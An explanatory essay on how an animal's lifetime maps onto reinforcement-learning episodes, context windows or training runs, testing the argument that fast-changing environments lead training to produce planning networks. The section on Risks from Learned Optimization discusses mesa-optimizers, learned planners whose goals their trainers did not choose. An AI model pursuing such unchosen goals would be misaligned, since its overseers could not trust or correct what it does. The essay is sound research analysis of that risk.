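# Whether an animal lifetime corresponds to a training episode, a context window or a training run

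## What is the argument from animals, and why does it need a lifetime?

Animals get their bodies and behaviour partly from their genes and partly from what happens to them after birth. *Predictability Shapes Adaptation* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025) illustrates the difference with certain songbirds, which develop the song of their species even when they grow up hearing no other bird, and a water flea, which grows a protective helmet only if it detects the chemical traces of predators. Learning and planning are flexible in the same way as the helmet, since they let an animal adapt to circumstances its ancestors never met. Biologists link the balance between inheritance and flexibility to how fast the environment changes. A fixed response works well when conditions stay stable for many generations, but if they change too quickly, an inherited response is out of date by the time the animal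 uses it, and selection favours animals that can learn.

Some writers on artificial intelligence extend this reasoning to machines. A neural network also gets its behaviour from many small changes that preserve whatever succeeds. They argue that if the network's surroundings change too fast for this slow process to keep up, training should produce a network that plans, as some animals do. This would matter for AI safety because a system that plans must have a goal, which its trainers may not have chosen. But an animal's life has an obvious beginning and end, while several different stretches of training might correspond to a lifetime.

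### Terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its *weights*. It uses an input to compute intermediate values, its *activations*, and from these it computes an output. The activations depend on the input and last only while the network processes it, while the weights stay the same until somebody trains the network further.

*Gradient descent* is the usual way of setting the weights. The procedure measures the network's error L on a batch of examples, calculates for each weight the direction of change that would reduce the error, and moves every weight a small step that way:

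θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − η∇L(θₙ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L for the slope of the error and η for the size of the step. A *training run* is the whole sequence of these steps, from the starting weights to the final ones. The small networks in the experiments of Ku and colleagues each went through 50,000 steps, with 128 short sequences of data at every step.

In *reinforcement learning*, the network controls an agent that acts in an environment, and training aims to increase a numerical reward. An *episode* is one run of the agent from a reset to an end point, such as one attempt at a maze. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a network by reward over many related tasks so that it adapts well to new ones. In the version closest to the animal case, the weights stay fixed while it adapts. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of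 a robot chef that has practised in many kitchens and must find out where the pots are in the next one. Several episodes may share one hidden task of this kind, and the agent's memory carries over between them. Together these episodes form a *task block*, which the survey calls a "trial" or "lifetime", although psychologists use "trial" for a single choice.

A language model, which predicts and produces text, has a *context window*, the stretch of text or other input it can take into account at once. If a user puts a few worked examples of an unfamiliar task into the context, the model often does the task better, even though its weights don't change. Researchers call this *in-context learning*.

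These cases involve two levels of change. The *outer loop* slowly changes the inherited settings, through natural selection in animals and usually through gradient descent on the weights in machines. The *inner loop* is the faster adaptation that happens while those settings stay fixed. It changes *temporary state*, such as activations or the contents of a context, which is lost when the inner loop ends. *Hard-coded* behaviour comes from the outer loop and does not depend on what happens during the inner loop. A *planner* chooses actions by predicting and comparing the consequences of several options, as a chess program does with moves.

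### The premises

With these terms the argument from animals takes four lines.

1. Inherited behaviour changes only from one generation to the next, so it cannot keep up with surroundings that change faster.
2. Under such change, natural selection favours animals that work out what to do during their own lives.
3. Gradient descent is a selection process too: settings that lead to success persist, and others give way.
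4. Therefore, training a network under comparable change should favour planners.

The biological half of the argument is old. Richard Dawkins compared genes to programmers who must write all their instructions in advance and can then only hope for the best. According to LitCharts' guide to *The Selfish Gene*, this gamble is less risky if the organism can learn and can imagine scenarios before it acts. In formal biological models, learning helps only under certain conditions, notably that the animal has reliable cues to learn from. The value of planning also depends a good deal on the surroundings. In simulations of predators and prey, Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, found that planning gave a significant advantage on land and none in water.

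However, the phrase "work out what to do" covers both learning and planning. An animal that turns left after finding food there ten times has learned something, but it need not have compared the consequences of turning left and turning right. The argument's conclusion is about planners, so evidence that change favours learning is not enough to support it.

Evolution works through the survival and reproduction of whole organisms, while gradient descent calculates an adjustment for every weight at once. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, still likens the two because both amplify whatever seems to perform well. The philosopher Daniel Grimmer gives a more exact version in *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*. Starting from mutation and selection, Grimmer derives that the path of a Darwinian lineage is formally equivalent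 to noisy gradient *ascent* (the same procedure with the sign reversed) on the logarithm of fitness.

This is strong support for the premise. But in Grimmer's scheme, a network's starting weights and learning rule together climb the fitness landscape, and these change only between training runs. The weight updates within a run correspond to an animal's development after birth. So one can accept that evolution and gradient ascent are the same kind of process and still deny that ordinary training is the counterpart of evolution.

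### *Risks from Learned Optimization*

In AI safety, the comparison with evolution is best known from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Gradient descent fits this definition and is called the *base optimizer*. If the network it produces also searches in this way, the network is a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word for "below". A chess program whose search a programmer wrote by hand is not a mesa-optimizer, because the search did not come from training. A system can also produce good results without being an optimizer at all, as a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Evan Hubinger made a related point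 on the podcast AXRP: two networks can behave identically throughout training even if one searches and the other uses a collection of rules of thumb.

Hubinger and colleagues use evolution and humans to illustrate mesa-optimizers. Selection acts on reproductive success, and most organisms, such as plants, rely on heuristics that selection has tuned. Humans also search for ways to reach goals of their own, and those goals can conflict with reproductive success, as when people decide not to have children. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say they do not expect the comparison to hold up under intense scrutiny and call it only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They base their case on a set of conditions that they think favour mesa-optimizers.

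The condition nearest to the argument from animals is diversity. Suppose that an environment comes in N instances, each of which requires a completely different policy. The base optimizer can apply P bits of optimization power, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Producing a network that can itself apply x bits of search to whichever instance it meets costs f(x) of these. The rest goes into tuning hard-coded responses, and it has to stretch over all N instances. Each instance then receives a total of

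(P − f(x))/N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. If f rises ever more steeply, the best x lies where f′(x) = N, unless the budget runs out before that. More instances thus mean more search inside the network. Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x². With ten instances the best x is 5, and internal search raises the total per instance from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5, which is hardly worth having. With a hundred instances the best x is 50, and the total rises from 100 to 125. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications, and they expect it to show only the direction of the pull.

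They list other conditions that make search more or less likely. Pressure towards short descriptions favours search, because a general method for getting through mazes takes less space to write down than every turn of one long maze. Memory also favours it, since a network that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a computation. A penalty on computing time works against it. Evolution selects on DNA, which shapes the brain only indirectly, and this rewards compact methods, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* uses this difference to question whether humans are good evidence about trained networks.

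### Comparable to what?

The diversity condition depends on N, which can't be determined until someone decides what counts as an instance. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in another footnote that an environment can be divided into instances at several levels, and that it can be unclear which of two environments has more. They address this by holding the number of instances constant at every level but one. That is enough to compare two training environments, but applying a result from animals also requires knowing which level of training corresponds to the animal's life.

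*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) includes a navigation task that illustrates the difficulty. An agent moves through a set of rooms in search of an invisible goal, and an episode ends when the agent reaches it. The goal stays in the same place for 200 episodes and then moves. If each episode is a generation, the environment is very stable, because the next generation finds the goal in the same place 199 times out of 200. If a generation is a stretch of 200 episodes, the goal is somewhere new for every generation, so inherited routes are useless. If it is a training run covering many such stretches, the goal moves repeatedly within one lifetime. The argument from animals therefore predicts hard-coded behaviour if a lifetime is one episode, and adaptation if it is either of the longer periods.

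The same ambiguity exists in nature. The seasons change several times in a squirrel's life, but food runs short every winter, generation after generation. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* treats hoarding nuts as an instinct that evolution reached far more easily than it could have produced a squirrel that plans. Fast change within a lifetime does not require learning if the right response stays the same across lifetimes. Ku and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by choosing a unit beforehand, and "stability" would have been a different quantity if they had chosen another. They liken a network's weights to genes and its use of a prompt to an animal's flexibility, and they define environmental stability as how consistent the task is from one prompt to the next during training.

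### The four roles of a lifetime

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues that evolution is a bad analogy for AI training. It describes evolution as a cycle in which a generation of animals is born, learns, and dies, losing what it learned, and differences in reproductive success then slightly shift the traits of the species. An animal's life fills four roles in this cycle at once. For the argument from animals, a stretch of training counts as a *lifetime* if it fills all four.

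Some machine-learning systems meet the test by design. In *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent acts for a lifetime at least as long as one episode. The environment may reset several times during that lifetime, but the agent's internal state carries over. The outer loop is an evolution strategy, a method that tries random variations of the weights and moves towards the better ones.

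| Role | In an animal | In the 2021 agent |
|---|---|---|
| Something inherited stays fixed | The genome | The weights |
| Something else adapts | The brain, through learning | The internal state, which changes at every step |
| The adaptation disappears at the end | The animal dies | The next lifetime begins from a random state |
| Success over the whole unit decides what the next one inherits | Reproductive success | The sum of rewards over the lifetime |

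The argument depends on each role. If the inherited settings could change during the unit, the outer loop could track the surroundings by itself, and there would be less need for anything faster. If nothing else could adapt, all behaviour would have to be hard-coded. If the adaptation survived the unit, later units could start from what earlier ones had learned.

The scoring matters because exploration lowers early rewards and raises later ones, so it is worthwhile only where the later gains count. Beck and colleagues describe two ways of scoring a task block. In one, rewards count from the first step of the first episode. In the other, rewards from some initial episodes don't count, which encourages the agent to take more risks while exploring.

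Three stretches of training could correspond to an animal's lifetime. The first is the episode, or a task block of several episodes. In *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning* (2021), an agent's "life cycle" lasts eight episodes of at most 200 steps each. The second is the context window. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* compares gradient descent to human evolution and in-context learning to human learning, which makes the context window the natural unit. The third is the whole training run. *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2024) defines an agent's position in its "lifetime" as the share of its total training interactions it has completed.

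## What kind of change favours learning, and what kind favours planning?

The argument from animals starts with surroundings that change too fast for inherited behaviour to keep up, but "within-lifetime variability" can describe two patterns of change. Suppose a beetle hatches in a wood where only one of two fungi is edible, and its offspring hatch in a wood where only the other is edible. Conditions differ *between lives* if each wood stays the same while a beetle lives in it, but they shift *during a life* if the edible fungus changes from week to week. An inherited taste for one fungus fails in both cases, but learning helps more in one than in the other.

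In *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019) report that theorists broadly agree that the predictability and timescale of environmental change matter most for the evolution of learning. They also point out that "change" is ambiguous in biology too, with markedly different meanings in different models, and they argue for standard measures of it.

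### Stephens's model

An animal can learn something useful only if its future resembles its past in some way, so learning depends on regularity, even though people often describe it as an adaptation to change. The biologist David Stephens addressed this tension in *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (*Behavioral Ecology*, 1991) by separating predictability between generations from predictability within a generation. Bergman and Feldman, in *On the Evolution of Learning* (1994), summarise his conclusion as being that the advantage of learning lies in dealing with events that change between generations but are regular within one.

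A calculation with invented numbers, much simpler than a real biological model, shows why both halves of that conclusion matter. A beetle eats ten meals in its life. At each meal exactly one of the two fungi is edible, and choosing it earns one point. Let b be the probability that the beetle's inherited preference is right when it hatches, and w the probability that the fungus edible at one meal is still edible at the next.

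A beetle with a fixed preference eats the same fungus all its life. If the wood never changes (w = 1), the beetle's expected score is 10b points. If the edible fungus is random at each meal after the first (w = ½), the beetle can expect b points from the first meal and 4.5 from the other nine. A learning beetle guesses at its first meal and then eats whichever fungus was edible last time, so its expected score is ½ + 9w points.

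| | Predictable within a life (w = 1) | Unpredictable within a life (w = ½) |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable between generations (b = 1)** | Fixed preference 10, learner 9.5 | Fixed preference 5.5, learner 5 |
| **Unpredictable between generations (b = ½)** | Fixed preference 5, learner 9.5 | Fixed preference 5, learner 5 |

The learner has the advantage only in the lower left cell, where lives differ but each is predictable. In the upper left cell, the learner wastes part of its first meal finding out what it could have inherited. In the right-hand column, the last meal carries no information about the next one, so the learner does no better than chance however much experience it has. Since learning takes time and a nervous system that can store the results, selection would tend to remove learning there.

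So change during a life favours learning if experience remains a guide for long enough to use; fast change alone is not enough. If the edible fungus has a 90% chance of staying the same from one meal to the next, the learner expects 8.6 points, against 5 for a beetle whose inherited preference is no better than a guess. Learning can also work when the edible fungus changes constantly but in a regular pattern. For example, a beetle that learned to alternate would do very well if the edible fungus switched after every meal.

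The length of life also matters. In a steady wood, a learner that eats T meals expects T − ½ points, while a fixed preference that is right with probability b expects bT, so learning does better if b is below 1 − 1/(2T). This threshold is 0.95 for ten meals but 0.75 for two, so a beetle that lives for only two meals should follow its inherited preference even if that preference is wrong a fifth of the time. *Learning Not to Learn* (Lange and Sprekeler, 2020), which builds on this line of work, reports a similar effect of short lifetimes in trained networks.

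Real animals can also combine the two. A beetle that starts with its inherited preference and corrects it after the first meal expects b + 9 points in a steady wood, which is never less than 10b. Fixed behaviour can therefore be better in stable conditions only because of the disadvantages of learning, which this calculation leaves out.

### Selection experiments on fruit flies

Theory of this kind had little experimental support for a long time. In *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, Dunlap and Stephens (2009) wrote that biologists had "few hard facts about how learning evolves". They bred fruit flies under different patterns of change to gather evidence. Aimee Dunlap also describes the work in a doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009).

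The experiment ran for 30 generations and varied two things. The *reliability of experience* was how well a fly's own experience indicated the best action, and the *fixity of the best action* was how consistently the same action remained best. These correspond roughly to Stephens's predictability within and between generations.

Whether learning is favoured depends on both how reliable experience is and how fixed the best action is. Leaving aside any drawbacks of learning itself, a fly that follows its experience chooses correctly as often as that experience is reliable, while a fly with the right inborn preference chooses correctly as often as the best action stays the same. If experience is right 90% of the time and the usual best action only 60%, the fly that learns does better. If the best action never changes, even perfectly reliable experience adds nothing. Dunlap-Lehtilä found that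 the interaction of reliability and fixity determined whether learning or non-learning evolved, as this reasoning predicts.

These flies are better evidence for the premise than a comparison of clever and less clever species would be, because the experimenters set the conditions themselves and didn't have to guess what conditions the animals' ancestors lived in. This let them show that some kinds of change fail to produce learning.

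A second experiment in the thesis varied the reliability of smells and colours separately. After 40 generations, flies from populations in which smells had been reliable learned better about smells than about colours, and the reverse held where colours had been reliable. Dunlap and Stephens (2014) call this readiness to learn some things more easily than others "prepared learning" in *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*. In the terms of the argument from animals, the outer loop shaped both whether there was a useful inner loop and which information it would use.

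However, the task was simple. *Origins of Knowledge*, a review of research on what animals know without experience, describes the method as pairing an unpleasant taste with a colour or a smell over dozens of generations. A fly can succeed at this by forming an association, without having to predict the results of different actions.

### A test with evolving networks

Kozielska and Weissing tested the theory in *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (2024), using a simulation that puts both loops into a neural network. Each of 1,000 animals has a ten-node network that predicts how nutritious a food item is from a cue such as its colour or smell. The animal inherits 33 network values from its parent, along with a learning rate and, in some simulations, the length of its learning period.

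In the standard version, a life lasts 500 time steps. The animal spends the first part of it sampling food. After each sample, the simulation adjusts the four connections that lead to the network's output:

Δw = L(Q − Qₚ)x

Here Δw is the change in a connection's weight, L is the learning rate, Q is the food's true quality, Qₚ is the network's prediction and x is the activity of the node the connection comes from. The correction grows with the error and is zero when the prediction is correct. For the rest of its life the animal forages. At each step it receives five food items and eats the one its network rates highest. The more energy it gathers, the more offspring it has on average. Apart from rare mutations, the offspring inherit the weights their parent was born with, not the corrections it made while learning.

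Conditions stayed constant throughout each life and changed every generation, every ten generations or every hundred. Learning evolved readily, but it was less likely to do so in relatively constant environments, where inherited weights were good enough, and in short-lived animals, because sampling would have taken up too much of their lives. Both results agree with Stephens's reasoning.

More surprisingly, once learning had evolved, the frequency and size of environmental change had little effect on the learning rate, the length of the learning period or the average performance after learning. Shorter lifespans, however, clearly led to fewer samples and larger corrections after each one. So when the theory is applied to machines, the length of the chosen unit matters separately from how often conditions change between units.

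Kozielska and Weissing left change during a lifetime to future work, so their simulation covers only the left-hand column of the table. It also shows that a weight can belong to more than one loop. Evolution set the starting values of four of the connections, learning then changed them, and offspring inherited only the starting values.

### When planning pays

None of these animals, real or simulated, had to plan. The most useful biological evidence about planning comes from Mugan and MacIver's simulation of a prey animal trying to reach safety before a predator catches it. They started from the move of vertebrates from water to land around 380 million years ago, which let the animals see about 100 times farther. An animal that sees a predator earlier has more time to think about what to do.

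The simulation used a grid of 15 by 15 cells. The prey always started in the same place and the predator in a random one. The predator was on average one and a half times as fast as the prey. At each step, it had a 75% chance of chasing the prey and otherwise moved at random.

Mugan and MacIver gave the prey one of two ways to choose its moves:

- **Planning.** Before every move, the prey simulated its own possible moves and the predator's responses, and it used the results to decide where to go. The researchers varied the number of simulated states from 1 to 5,000. Even 5,000 states reached only about six moves ahead if all four directions were open, while the shortest way to safety took fourteen.
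- **Habit.** The prey picked a complete route from a collection of routes that had worked before, with a preference for those that had earned the most reward. It then followed the route to the end, whatever the predator did.

The habit prey was deliberately given routes from successful escapes by the planning prey at 5,000 states. If it had learned its routes by trial and error, it might have done worse simply because it knew less, and the comparison would have mixed the effect of knowledge with the effect of the method of choosing.

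In open water, more planning improved survival, especially when the prey could see far. But the successful routes were very similar and tended to follow the edges of the grid. Once planning had found these routes, a prey that reused them out of habit did about as well as one that kept planning, with no statistically significant difference at any of the five visual ranges.

For the land simulations, the researchers added obstacles that blocked both movement and sight, with 20 random layouts at each of ten levels of clutter. Planning and habit again performed similarly where there was very little clutter or a great deal of it, but planning clearly did better at middle levels (p < 0.0001). These middle-level layouts had open ground next to patches of cover, as a savanna does, so the prey could hide behind an obstacle or lure the predator to one side before running to the other. Whether such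 a move worked depended on where the predator was at that moment, which could not be built into a stored route.

Mugan and MacIver then matched their layouts to real habitats by measuring how unevenly the gaps were distributed. Planning beat habit in the 139 layouts that resembled land (p < 10⁻⁹). It had no significant advantage in the 70 that resembled coastal water with small patches of seagrass (p = 0.07) or in the 42 that resembled coral reefs and other cluttered water (p = 0.3). A p-value shows how easily chance could have produced a difference at least as large, so these figures are good evidence that planning helped on land, but they do not measure how much. The larger number of land layouts also made a difference there easier to detect.

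Planning had an advantage over habit only when good eyesight and patchy ground occurred together. In the layouts with the greatest variety of successful routes, the researchers limited the planning prey's sight to at most five cells. Its survival fell to about the level of prey that relied on habit but could see much further, because the planner often had to guess where the predator was.

Even in the layouts that most favoured planning, the prey did not need to plan constantly. Prey that followed habits in poorly connected areas, and planned only when entering and crossing well-connected ones, had a survival rate that did not differ significantly from that of prey that always planned. Using habits saves time, because planning time grows exponentially with the number of steps ahead, while a habit takes the same time however long the route. Evidence from rats gives some support to this division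 between habit and planning. When rats pause at a choice point in a maze, activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, represents places ahead of them.

### What the simulation counts as a life

Each run of the simulation ended when the prey reached safety, the predator caught it, or 200 steps had passed. In open water the average run lasted 19 steps. Reinforcement-learning researchers would call each run an episode, and it resembles a life only in that it could end in death. The planner's estimate of the predator's location lasted for one episode, while the habit prey's record of successful routes carried over to the next. Captures did not change that record.

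Nothing evolved in the simulation either. Mugan and MacIver built both kinds of prey by hand and counted how often each survived. A higher survival rate suggests that natural selection could favour planning in animals that can already plan, but it doesn't show that the ability would evolve in the first place.

Mugan and MacIver also gave the planner a complete map and an accurate model of how the predator chose its moves. A real animal would have to inherit or learn these, and either would take resources. The habit prey was seriously handicapped because it could not react to the predator once it had set off. An animal with many inborn reactions, such as moving behind the nearest obstacle whenever a predator appears, would respond to each new position without simulating anything. They did not include such an animal, so part of the planner's advantage may have come from reacting to the predator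 rather than from planning, a distinction that also matters for trained networks.

Still, the simulation shows how planning could help under a kind of change that makes learning less useful. The predator's position kept changing during the episode, partly at random, and a route that was safe last time could be fatal this time. But the map and the predator's way of hunting stayed the same. A habit works only if the right action stays the same from one occasion to the next, whereas a planner can cope with a different right action every time, as long as the rules that connect actions to consequences stay the same.

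With the predator present, a mistake could also be fatal. A beetle that eats the wrong fungus in the calculation above loses one point and can use what it learned at the next meal, but a captured animal gets no second attempt. Planning lets an animal reject a fatal route without trying it.

Mugan and MacIver call a situation "habitizable" if its threats and opportunities stay where they are. They suggest that planning is still useful in such a situation while the surroundings are unfamiliar. An animal that moves into a new territory might plan its way around a predator's den, and then turn the successful path into a habit. They think planning probably evolved in settings like this, before any animal used it against a moving predator.

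The biological premise is therefore easier to defend as two separate claims. Natural selection favours learning when conditions differ between lives but last long enough within each life for the animal to use what it learns. It favours planning when situations are too new, or mistakes too harmful, for trial and error, provided that the animal knows enough about how its surroundings work to predict the consequences of its actions and has time to do so.

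## What does the argument predict if a lifetime is an episode?

Whether an episode fills the four roles of a lifetime depends on the agent, especially on whether the agent has a memory. An episode looks like a natural counterpart of an animal's life because it begins and ends, the agent acts in between, and the episode's score influences how the weights change afterwards.

### Agents with and without memory

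A *recurrent* neural network has a memory, called its *hidden state*, made up of some of its activations from the previous step. At each step, it uses the hidden state and the new observation to compute an action and the next hidden state. Suppose the trainers adjust the weights only at the end of each episode, to raise the total reward per episode, and start the next episode with a blank hidden state. The episode then fills all four roles, with the weights corresponding to the genome and the hidden state to what an animal learns.

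Many agents have no hidden state and compute each action from the current observation alone. Nothing inside such an agent changes during an episode, so it can't adapt. If it comes to the same junction twice, it chooses the same way both times, even if its first choice led to a dead end. An episode is therefore not a lifetime for this agent. However fast its surroundings change, training can only find the fixed set of reactions that scores best on average.

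Beck and colleagues point out that a policy that ignores the past can earn the maximum reward in the standard reinforcement-learning problem, where the agent observes the full state of a single environment. Memory becomes useful when something relevant is hidden, such as the position of a goal.

The argument from animals predicts that training an agent with memory should produce adaptation if the hidden facts differ from one episode to the next but stay predictable within each. If the same response works every time, training should produce hard-coded behaviour instead.

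### Memory that outlasts an episode

An agent's memory can last longer than an episode. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent agent on blocks of several episodes in the same environment and reset its hidden state only when the environment changed. At every step, the network received the observation, its previous action, the reward and a signal marking the end of each episode. In the outer loop, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the weights to increase the total reward over the whole block. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the weights as changing once every K episodes, while the hidden state adapts throughout.

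In this set-up, an episode is too short to be a lifetime because the agent keeps what it learns after the episode ends. The task block is the unit that fills all four roles.

A maze experiment by Duan and colleagues shows what changes when an agent keeps its memory between episodes. The agent had two episodes in each maze to find a target, using only camera images. It gained 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 points for every step. After training, the researchers tested the agent on 1,000 mazes generated separately from the training ones. Successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of the mazes the second run was no longer than the first. If the agent had started each episode with a blank memory, the two averages should have been about equal, since neither the maze nor the weights had changed. However, the agent sometimes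 failed to use what it had found and searched the maze again. These figures come from the best training run, and performance varied a great deal with the random starting weights.

Scoring is the other role that moves to the task block. Zheng and colleagues tested how much this matters in a small world with three objects. Object A was worth anything from −1 to 1 point, B was always worth zero or less, and C was worth between 0 and 0.5. The values stayed fixed over many episodes. On average A is worth nothing and C a quarter of a point, so an agent maximising reward in the current episode alone should go to C. But the better of A and C is worth about 0.4 points on average, so over many episodes the agent does better if it tries A once to learn its value. Zheng and colleagues trained a network to give the agent extra rewards to guide its learning. The network guided the agent better when they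 scored it on the reward from all the episodes together than on single episodes, because the single-episode score penalised any episode in which the agent tried A and lost.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed nearly the same method in the same year but divided the time differently. They drew a new task and reset the hidden state at the start of every episode, so each episode in their experiments was one task block.

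The distinction between a single episode and a block of several is partly a matter of definition. In their formal treatment, Beck and colleagues count the identity of the task (for instance, which maze the agent is in) as a part of the environment that the agent can't observe. A block of several episodes then becomes one long episode in a larger, partly hidden environment. The argument from animals therefore depends on when the agent's memory is erased and over what period its rewards are counted. A reset that returns the agent to its starting position but leaves its memory intact doesn't correspond to an animal's death.

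Researchers in this field often use "lifetime" as a technical term, but they don't all mean the same stretch of time:

| Source | Name for the unit | What it contains | What adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Trial | Several episodes in one environment | Hidden state |
| Wang and colleagues | Episode | One task, such as 100 choices | Hidden state |
| Lange and Sprekeler | Lifetime | One episode of T steps | Hidden state |
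| Beck and colleagues | Lifetime or trial | One or more episodes of one task | Depends on the method |
| Zheng and colleagues | Lifetime | All of an agent's training, such as 200 episodes | Weights |

*A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls methods like the last one "multi-lifetime" because their outer loop improves something that many agents use in turn, each learning from scratch. So a paper's claim that agents adapt "within a lifetime" may refer to changes in the hidden state over a hundred steps or changes in the weights over a thousand episodes.

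### What the hidden state can learn

Much of the evidence comes from *bandit* problems, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. An agent repeatedly chooses between several arms with unknown payouts and must balance trying out arms against using the one that looks best.

Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 20,000 episodes, each with a new pair of arms and 100 choices. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new pairs. It lost less reward than two well-known algorithms designed for bandits, though more than the theoretically optimal method. These are averages over the five best of 100 training settings. Because the weights were frozen, any improvement had to come from the activations. The improvement depended on the rewards from the network's own choices, since performance fell to chance when the researchers removed reward from its inputs.

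In another of their experiments, the agent had to give up reward to gain information. It had five pulls and eleven arms to choose from. One arm gave 5 points and nine gave 1 point each. The eleventh gave at most 1 point, and the exact amount revealed which arm was worth 5. A random pick among the other ten arms yields 1.4 points on average and the informative arm yields 0.55, so the informative arm would be a bad choice in a life of one pull but is an excellent first choice in a life of five. The trained agent pulled the informative arm first and the best arm from then on.

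The payouts in these problems stayed the same throughout an episode. Wang and colleagues also tried arms whose chances of reward changed during the episode, slowly in some episodes and quickly in others. The network reacted more strongly to each new result in the fast-changing episodes. This agrees with Stephens's point that learning needs some regularity within a life. Even the fast-changing arms stayed the same long enough for recent results to be useful, and the agent could learn the speed of change from its rewards.

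Such networks can approach the best possible use of experience. Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, explain why with the example of a biologist who finds a new insect species and wants to predict how long its members are. Species' average lengths are normally distributed around 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The first three specimens measure 16, 12 and 15 cm. Their mean is 14.3 cm, but species that long are rare, so the best estimate of the species' average is slightly lower, at about 13.8 cm. A network trained on many species learns to make nearly the same correction. The outer loop has stored what is typical of species in the weights, and the hidden state adds the evidence about this one. Binz and colleagues note that, after training, these predictions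 require no further weight changes.

They also say they know of no theorem that guarantees training will find this solution, and the bandit experiments of Duan and colleagues show that it sometimes doesn't. With five arms and ten pulls, their network scored 6.7 points, about the same as the best algorithms for the problem. With fifty arms and 500 pulls, it scored 438.9, against 463.7 for a close approximation to the optimal method. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate that method, it did equally well, so the network was capable of the better strategy but the outer loop had failed to find it.

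### When it pays not to learn

All these networks adapted, but the argument from animals also predicts that some networks should not. Lange and Sprekeler tested that prediction with a bandit task simple enough to analyse mathematically.

The agent chooses between two arms on each of the T pulls in its lifetime. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The uncertain arm has an average reward μ that stays fixed within a lifetime but differs between lifetimes. μ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation s, so the uncertain arm is usually the worse one. Individual rewards from that arm vary around μ with standard deviation σ. For an animal, s represents how much conditions differ between lives, σ how hard those conditions are to learn, and T how long the animal lives.

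A sensible agent tries the uncertain arm n times and then settles on whichever arm looks better. Its expected total reward is

−n + (T − n) × E[μ × p(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is the agent's estimate of μ after n pulls, p(μ̂ > 0) is the probability that this estimate is positive, and E stands for the average over lifetimes. The first term is the cost of exploring, which is one point per pull on average. The second is what the agent earns in the remaining T − n pulls, when it uses the uncertain arm only if its estimate is above zero. The estimate itself combines the inherited expectation of −1 with the average payout r̄ that the agent has seen:

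μ̂ = (−1/s² + n r̄/σ²) / (1/s² + n/σ²)

The inherited expectation matters more than experience when there are few pulls or the payouts are very noisy, but experience matters more after many pulls. The best number of exploratory pulls, n, maximizes the expected total payout. Lange and Sprekeler found it numerically for many combinations of s, σ and T. Their solutions showed a sharp boundary between combinations where the agent should explore and learn and those where it should never pull the uncertain arm.

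The case without noise, which Lange and Sprekeler do not work out separately, can be solved by hand and shows where the boundary comes from. If σ is zero, a single pull reveals μ exactly. That pull costs one point on average, and each of the remaining T − 1 pulls then earns μ or 0, whichever is larger. Exploring therefore pays when

(T − 1) × E[max(μ, 0)] > 1

| Standard deviation s | Chance that the uncertain arm is better | Average gain per later pull | Shortest lifetime at which exploring pays |
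|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.0042 | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.083 | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 30.9% | 0.40 | 4 pulls |

More variation between lives makes learning worthwhile sooner, as the argument from animals predicts. But an agent with s = 1 and a lifetime of ten pulls does best if it never tries the uncertain arm, even though that arm would be better in about one life out of six and a single pull would show whether it is. The agent would give up one point to find out and expect to gain only 0.75 points from knowing.

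Noise pushes the boundary further out. If σ is as large as s, both equal to 1, the shortest lifetime at which exploring pays rises from 14 pulls to 41. If σ is 2, it is 164, and the agent needs four exploratory pulls. (These figures assume, as the formula does, that the agent decides on n in advance.)

Lange and Sprekeler conclude that hard-coded behaviour suits two situations. In the first, which is familiar from biology, the same response is right for almost every individual. In the second, adapting would bring a large benefit, but the individual would not live long enough to enjoy it. An environment can therefore vary a great deal between episodes and still favour hard-coded behaviour.

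To check whether training finds these solutions, they then trained recurrent networks for 30,000 episodes at each of many combinations of s and σ. They counted how often each network tried the uncertain arm in new episodes where the safe arm was better. As the mathematics predicted, the networks fell into two regimes, and the boundary between them moved with the lifetime. In a network from the learning regime, the hidden state settled into one of two patterns, depending on which arm was better, while in a network from the other regime it appeared to settle into the same pattern either way. Both networks had a memory and received the reward as an input, so both had the means to adapt.

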